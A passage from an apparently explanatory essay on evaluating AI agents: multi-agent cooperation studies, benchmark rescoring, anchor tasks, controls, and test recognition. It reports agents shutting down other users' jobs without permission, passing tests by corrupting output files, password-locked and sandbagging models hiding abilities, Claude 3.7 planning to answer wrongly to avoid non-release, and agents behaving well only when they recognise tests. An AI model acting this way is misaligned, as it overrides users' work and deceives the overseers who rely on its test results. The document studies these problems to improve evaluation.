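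Some partners offered no real chance to cooperate, so an agent that always cooperated could lose. The contest scored what agents achieved, not how often they cooperated. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, the average score was 0.43. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline designed to act rationally.

An average score, like a cooperation rate, can hide differences between agents. An agent that scores 0.7 at haggling and 0.3 at choosing pubs has the same average as one with those scores reversed. To find such differences, the organisers labelled each setting in advance with the abilities it seemed to require, such as negotiation or persuasion. They used a statistical method called Measurement Layouts, which estimates how strong an agent must be in each ability to produce its pattern of scores. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in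 persuasion. The weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

With only five settings, these profiles are hard to interpret. Persuasion is a label on every setting except haggling, so an agent that seems persuasive may just be relatively bad at haggling. Only the pub setting is labelled with coordination, hidden information and social networks, so the scores can't show which of the three an agent lacks. More settings with different combinations of labels would help.

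All the teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and compete by writing better scaffolds. This made the contest fair and affordable, but the scores are weak evidence of what stronger models could do. Several participants also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that their agents had adapted to the partners and stories they practised on.

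### Agents that work for different people

Companies are starting to deploy agents in situations that resemble social dilemmas. If each researcher in a laboratory has an agent and all the agents share one computing budget, every agent can help its own user by taking more. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of this kind with a single coordinator agent that served all the users, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. The table gives results for two Claude models in three of the settings. The first two rows show the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked whoever had to give up the slot.

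| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

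The team members could message each other, and selfishness was only part of the reason they did badly. With the shared computing budget, many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66 to 10 percent. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When Paliskara and colleagues also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

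GPT and Qwen agents shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had better group results than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because the agents were stopping less valuable jobs. These runs would have scored worse on a measure of considerate behaviour but usually better on the group's total, which does not show that some users lost their work. A language model judged whether the agents had permission, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

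In the clinic scenarios where each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, Opus 5's teams succeeded 71.1 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for Sonnet 5's. Opus 5 was able to book urgent patients for the same day, but it often chose a later day to avoid displacing someone with a routine appointment, and the scoring counted this as a failure. Firmer instructions about same-day bookings and reminders to follow up raised its teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5 to 95.3 percent.

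Many of the personal assistants' failures came from the timing of messages. In at least 94 percent of completed team runs, someone sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but the request reached that agent's working text before it ordered in only 47 to 67 percent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. The agents honoured the request in 73 percent of these reruns, compared with 46 percent of reruns without the check. Better reasoning alone would probably have done little to prevent these failures, because an agent can't take account of a message it hasn't received.

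## Developing agents and ways of observing them together

In several cases, such as Paliskara and colleagues' rerun of personal assistants, evaluators learned what an agent could do only after they had changed the test. Under joint development, evaluators would revise a test whenever better agents exposed its limits, and would plan each revision so that they could still compare new agents with old ones.

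The comparison is difficult because the agent and the test both change. If $S_{\text{old},1}$ is the old agent's score on version 1 of a test and $S_{\text{new},2}$ is the new agent's score on version 2, then

$$S_{\text{new},2} - S_{\text{old},1} = \underbrace{(S_{\text{new},2} - S_{\text{old},2})}_{\text{change of agent}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{old},2} - S_{\text{old},1})}_{\text{change of test}}$$

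Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87.8 percent on the corrected airline test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 percent on the original. Of the 17.8-point difference, 7.4 points came from the corrections. To separate the effect of the corrections from the improvement in the agent, evaluators need the old agent's score on the corrected test, so they have to rerun the agent or rescore its saved runs.

### Keeping records for rescoring

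Companies withdraw old models, so evaluators may have only the records to work with. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to store everything the agent received, every step it took and its final submission, along with the grader's instructions and decision. It can be hard to reconstruct exactly what an agent saw, because its instructions can come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer. *Transect* (2026) recommends also keeping the settings of any later analysis, so that evaluators can tell whether a result changed because the evidence changed or because someone processed it differently.

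The record should also identify the task behind each result, as in the system *READY or Not* (2026) describes. Five runs of 20 tasks produce 100 results, but an evaluator who treats them as 100 separate tasks will overestimate the score's precision.

Kirgis and colleagues searched stored transcripts from the original τ-bench airline test for tasks that hardly any agent passed and that more capable agents failed more often. We would expect this pattern if the scoring penalised an improvement. They also measured how often a persistent customer talked the agent into breaking the airline's rules, which the test had never scored. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally likely to pass a task on all five attempts, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer roughly four times as often.

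A new rule can change scores greatly. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 4,487 runs that five software benchmarks had marked as passes. For each run, a language-model agent listed the task description's requirements, looked for one that the submitted code might violate and wrote a test for it. The test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the submitted code failed it. Another agent then checked that the task description required the tested behaviour.

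| Benchmark | Passes overturned | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |

In one task, the official tests checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another file. The agent passed by cutting the end off its file, which ruined the file.

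This audit covered only passes, so it could only lower scores, whereas the earlier audit by Dong and colleagues covered only failures and could only raise them. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new agent is better needs to check both, because checking passes alone may leave some of the new agent's best work counted as failure.

Yao and colleagues also tried a cheaper method on three of the benchmarks. It audits a few runs of each task and applies every test it finds to the rest. It cost $4,037, 84.6 percent less than the full audit, and overturned 72.4 percent of the passes that the full audit had overturned. But it overturned many that the full audit had accepted, mainly because some task descriptions were ambiguous. Out of every 100 passes on DeepSWE, the full audit accepts about 56 and the cheaper method accepts 36. If evaluators used the cheaper method on an old agent and the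 full audit on a new one, they would see a large improvement even if the agents were identical, so they have to rescore both agents with the same method.

Other researchers can do this only if they have the data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposes that evaluators publish results for every task in a common format. To show this is feasible, its authors built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test items. Each entry includes the original question, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its response and the scores. Anyone who finds a faulty answer key could then correct the scores of every model in the archive, including models that nobody can run any more.

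Some datasets in OpenEval have results from 252 models, but others have results from only 11, which is too few to estimate precisely how well a question separates strong models from weak ones. Publishing the questions also makes it easier for developers to train on them.

### Linking one version of a test to the next

Once evaluators replace the tasks, rescoring old records is no longer enough, and they need something that both versions of the test share. Test designers call this an anchor. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that anchors are usually tasks in both versions or test-takers who take both.

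Suppose an old agent scored 60 percent on version 1 and a new agent scores 60 percent on version 2, which is harder. Both agents also attempted a set of anchor tasks, and the old one passed 50 percent of them and the new one 73 percent. If the tasks follow the curve from item response theory with a discrimination of 1, the new agent's ability is higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 1 \text{ unit}$$

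With ten anchor tasks, each attempted once, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.95, nearly as large as the gain. With 200 tasks, it would be 0.21. CORE-Bench v1.1 kept only 14 of the original tasks unchanged, too few to link the two versions precisely.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examines a link made with shared test-takers, the seven models that METR measured on both its old and its new task suite. If *h* is a model's time horizon, the link is

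$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

If *β* were 1, the new suite would multiply every horizon by the same factor and leave the pace of progress unchanged. Costa estimates *β* at 1.21, with a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a horizon that doubles on the old suite grows about 2.3-fold on the new one. That would shorten METR's old doubling time of 165 days to about 137, close to the 131 days METR found after it changed the tasks.

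Seven models are too few to estimate the slope precisely. A link of this size can reliably detect only departures of about 25 percent or more from a slope of 1. Costa calculates that detecting a 10 percent departure would take about 31 models, or possibly fewer if evaluators deliberately chose models from across the range of old scores.

The choice of scale also matters. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 when he converted the scores to log-odds, which suggests that the new test shifts every score by about the same amount. It was 1.31 when he used plain percentages, which suggests that the new test also widens the gaps between models.

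Faulty anchors can mislead evaluators about every agent. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) fixes its scale for AI models on ten anchor benchmarks and acknowledges that any defects in them will spread to the rest. If new agents have trained on the anchor tasks, they will seem more capable than they are. If an answer key has errors that only better agents run into, those agents will seem less capable than they are, and the anchors will hide a real gain.

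Evaluators can use many anchors and drop any that have become unexpectedly easy or hard compared with the others. But an anchor may have become easier because the new agent has an ability its predecessors lacked, so evaluators should read the transcripts before dropping it.

### Testing under several conditions

Even a perfect link between test versions compares agents only under the conditions of those tests. Besides scaffolds and budgets, these conditions include technical settings, such as how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites evidence that such settings can change the ranking of leading models.

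Testing several budgets takes little extra compute, because evaluators can plot success against budget from one set of long runs. Each combination of scaffold and partner, however, needs its own runs. With three scaffolds, four partners, 20 tasks and five attempts at each task, evaluators would need 1,200 runs per agent. They could halve this by starting from one combination and changing only the scaffold or only the partner. They would then miss an agent that works well only with a scaffold and partner they had not tested together.

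Evaluators can also overstate an agent's ability by reporting only its best result. Suppose an agent has a 60 percent chance of passing each task under every one of 12 conditions. If evaluators run it once per condition on 20 tasks, its best score will average about 78 percent by luck alone. If they tried 12 conditions for the new agent and one for the old agent, they could mistake this luck for progress. They can avoid the problem by choosing each agent's best condition on one set of tasks and measuring its score on another.

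### Testing the test

If two agents get the same score, evaluators need to know whether the test would have revealed a difference between them. They can check this with a positive control, a model that they know has an ability.

Since evaluators rarely know everything a model can do, some researchers build models with a hidden ability they already know about. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They measured each model's full ability with the password, then tried to recover it without the password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered most of the ability. Poor examples were less effective, which could be a problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds what people can demonstrate.

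Hofstätter and colleagues studied the same question in 2025. Later that year, Taylor, Black and colleagues found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that further training restored the full performance of models built to hide their abilities, but sometimes improved ordinary models as well. An improvement after such training therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

Evaluators could check whether a test can detect gains by using pairs of models that differ in one known way. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) compared a model that had a planted secret with the model it was made from. Information extracted from inside the model with the secret helped an auditor discover it, but the same kind of information from the original model didn't. The bookkeeping firm could similarly train a copy of its agent to trace errors better, confirm the improvement directly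 and see whether the test score rises. One pair would prove little, since even if the test detected 8 of 10 planted gains, the 95 percent interval for its detection rate would run from 44 to 97 percent.

A planted ability has to resemble a natural one closely. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that the altered model should show the planted behaviour reliably and otherwise remain about as capable as before. If the training also damages the model, evaluators may notice the damage instead of the ability. *AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that results on models trained in one way often didn't carry over to models trained in another. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. If a test misses a planted gain, that is therefore strong evidence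 that the test is insensitive, but finding one is weaker evidence that it would find a natural gain.

A negative control is an agent that solves no tasks and so should score zero. Buntz (2026) reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that an agent built at the University of California, Berkeley, scored about 100 percent on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. It scored about 98 percent on another and 73 percent on the last. A high score on these benchmarks was therefore not sufficient evidence that an agent had solved the tasks, though the result doesn't prove that other agents got their scores dishonestly.

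A simpler negative control is an agent that does nothing. It may pass some tasks on an airline test where the right response is to refuse. Yao and colleagues use the same idea when they run a benchmark's tests on the unrepaired code. Any test that passes on that code cannot be used to tell whether an agent made the repair.

Undeserved passes can make real gains harder to see. If an agent passes a share *f* of tasks regardless of its ability, and solves a share *s* of the rest, its score is

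$$f + (1-f)\,s$$

When *f* is 40 percent, an agent that goes from solving 50 percent of the remaining tasks to solving 60 percent raises its overall score by only 6 points, from 70 to 76 percent.

### Planned tests and open searches

Evaluators who keep full records can score them in many ways, some of which will favour the new agent by luck. If two agents are equally good and evaluators compare them under 20 independent scoring rules at the usual 5 percent significance level, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. They can prevent this by fixing the tasks, conditions and scoring rule before seeing any results.

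A fixed plan covers only the abilities that someone thought to test, so evaluators also need to explore. They can look for anything unusual in one set of records and then test what they find on new records. Similarly, when language models are used to label transcripts, Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators refine the labelling instructions on some transcripts, then compare the models' labels with human judgements on transcripts they had set aside.

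Language models can also do some of the exploring. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used one model, the "scientist", to invent tasks for another, the "subject". Their program repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new type of task. It writes a short program containing instructions, specific examples and a way to score the answers. It also checks the program for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject.
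2. The scientist compares the proposal with the most similar existing tasks and discards it unless it is new in an interesting way.
3. The subject attempts the task several times. A script marks answers that can only be right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest.
4. The program saves the task and records it as an ability if the subject consistently succeeds or as a weakness if it consistently fails.

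With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about 10 cents per task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to make three simple changes to a sentence in order.

Human reviewers judged 92.2 percent of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic marks agreed well with human marks, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 means the marker accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. The automatic marker was slightly too generous, and it agreed less with people on tasks they rated very difficult. This lower agreement is a serious weakness for detecting gains, because a new ability is most likely to appear on difficult tasks.

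One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight shows how hard such tasks are to check. GPT-4o had to describe an object based on its front, side and top views. The front view apparently shows a square 4 units high with a 3-unit triangle on top, for a total height of 7, but the side view gives a total height of 5. GPT-4o described a pyramid with a height of 5 and didn't mention the contradiction.

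The scientist can also fail to propose a task. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as scientist, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including some of a kind GPT-4o hadn't proposed. One was to design a language for creatures that navigate by echo. Separate runs with GPT-4o as scientist had produced similar collections of tasks, so repeating the search wouldn't have found the missing kinds. GPT-4o hadn't run out of new tasks either, since about a fifth of its proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds.

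Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists. That should help, but models trained on much of the same text may overlook the same things. The experiments also used only written tasks that the subject answered in a single turn, so they could not have revealed an agent's skill at using tools over many hours or at working with a partner.

Evaluators could use such a search to compare two agents by giving both the same tasks. Lu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, which did worse in nearly every group of tasks. But the comparison will favour a new agent if evaluators pick out the tasks on which it happened to do well, so they should write fresh examples of each type of task and fix the scoring before running either agent. Tasks that reveal a real difference can then go into the next version of the planned test.

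### When developers train for the test

Revising tests in response to agents may seem self-defeating, because developers respond to the tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that every AI benchmark will eventually decay for this reason. It applies the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know which measure they will be judged by, they work to improve the measure instead of what it was supposed to track.

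The article goes too far in saying that AI models adapt during an evaluation, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed. But developers can train the next model to do well on the test, and they learn from each revision of the test what evaluators now consider important.

Revising a test can also introduce bias, because people who have seen the results may look hardest for faults that lower the score of the agent they expect to be best. Anthropic was in this position when it corrected the airline test.

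Held-out tasks, which evaluators keep secret from developers, help with both problems. Suppose an agent's score rises 20 points on public tasks and 5 points on secret tasks of the same kind and difficulty. About 15 points are probably specific to the public tasks, and the other 5 are better evidence of a general improvement. Secret tasks can also show whether a revised scoring rule works on results that nobody had seen when the rule was written.

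Keeping tasks secret has drawbacks. If evaluators have 200 tasks and keep half of them secret, the standard error of a score near 50 percent is 5 percentage points on the secret tasks, compared with 3.5 on the full set. Outsiders have also found many of the faults in public benchmarks, and they can't check tasks they can't see. Evaluators could publish tasks and results when they retire a version and keep a few anchors secret for longer. Until then, they could follow Kirgis and colleagues' suggestion and give independent evaluators restricted access to the transcripts.

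Issues in Science and Technology also recommends having several evaluators with different incentives and letting benchmarks expire unless someone shows that they still work. To reduce bias, the people revising a test could read transcripts without knowing which agent produced them. They could also examine both passes and failures, and apply every change to competitors' agents.

Independent evaluation is still scarce. Of the 71 quantitative results Costa selected, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Those results share tasks and methods, so they can't confirm one another as separate studies could.

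More evaluators would mean paying for much of the work more than once. The savings that Yao and colleagues report imply that the full audit of three benchmarks cost about $26,000, or roughly $9 per run. Human labour can be a larger expense. Taylor and colleagues allowed one team 240 person-hours to find out which of five models were hiding their abilities, and the team still misjudged three of them. Few organisations could afford that much labour for every new model.

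### Agents that recognise a test

Held-out tasks and independent evaluators don't help much if an agent can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluation assumes behaviour in tests is informative about behaviour in use. This assumption can fail even without a deliberate plan. In one experiment they describe, researchers evolved digital organisms and used tests to remove those that copied themselves too quickly. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly during the tests and quickly the rest of the time.

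In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a company believes there is a 50 percent chance that its coding agent would deliberately write insecure code. If so, the agent would do this on 1 percent of tasks, whether or not the task was a test. An unsafe agent would pass all of the company's 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent, so an agent that passes them all is almost certainly safe.

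Now suppose the agent recognises a share *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Its chance of passing all 1,000 is

$$\left(1 - 0.01\,(1-q)\right)^{1000}$$

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a bad agent passes all 1,000 | Chance that an agent is bad if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the agent recognises 99 percent of the tests, the company learns only as much from 1,000 tests as it would from 10 that the agent doesn't recognise. If the agent recognises all 1,000, the company learns nothing. The same is true of an agent that hides an ability whenever it recognises a test.

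An agent's ability to recognise tests limits every other way of making them more informative. A complete record still covers only what the agent did during the test. Scoring old and new agents under the same rule can be misleading if only the new one recognises the test. Anchor tasks are especially vulnerable because they stay in use longest. Varying the budget, scaffold or partner won't help if every version still looks like a test. Planted abilities show whether evaluators can find what training has hidden, but an agent that reasons about how to hide an ability might be easier or harder to catch. Automated searches may produce puzzles that no real user would set, which an agent could easily recognise as tests.

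Transcripts sometimes reveal that an agent has recognised a test. In an example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 read that a high score in biology would prevent its release and planned to answer some questions wrongly. It then decided that the situation was probably a test of its ethics and gave the correct answers. The score was accurate only because the model guessed what the evaluators were looking for. If it hadn't written down its reasoning, the transcript would have shown no sign of this.

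Evaluators can also score a sample of an agent's ordinary jobs under the same rule as its test and compare the results. A large gap could suggest that the agent behaves differently when tested, but it could also arise because the jobs are easier or harder than the test. Evaluators would need users' permission to read the records, and much real work has no answer key. Issues in Science and Technology cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that developers and evaluators still put far more effort into testing AI systems before release than into monitoring them afterwards.
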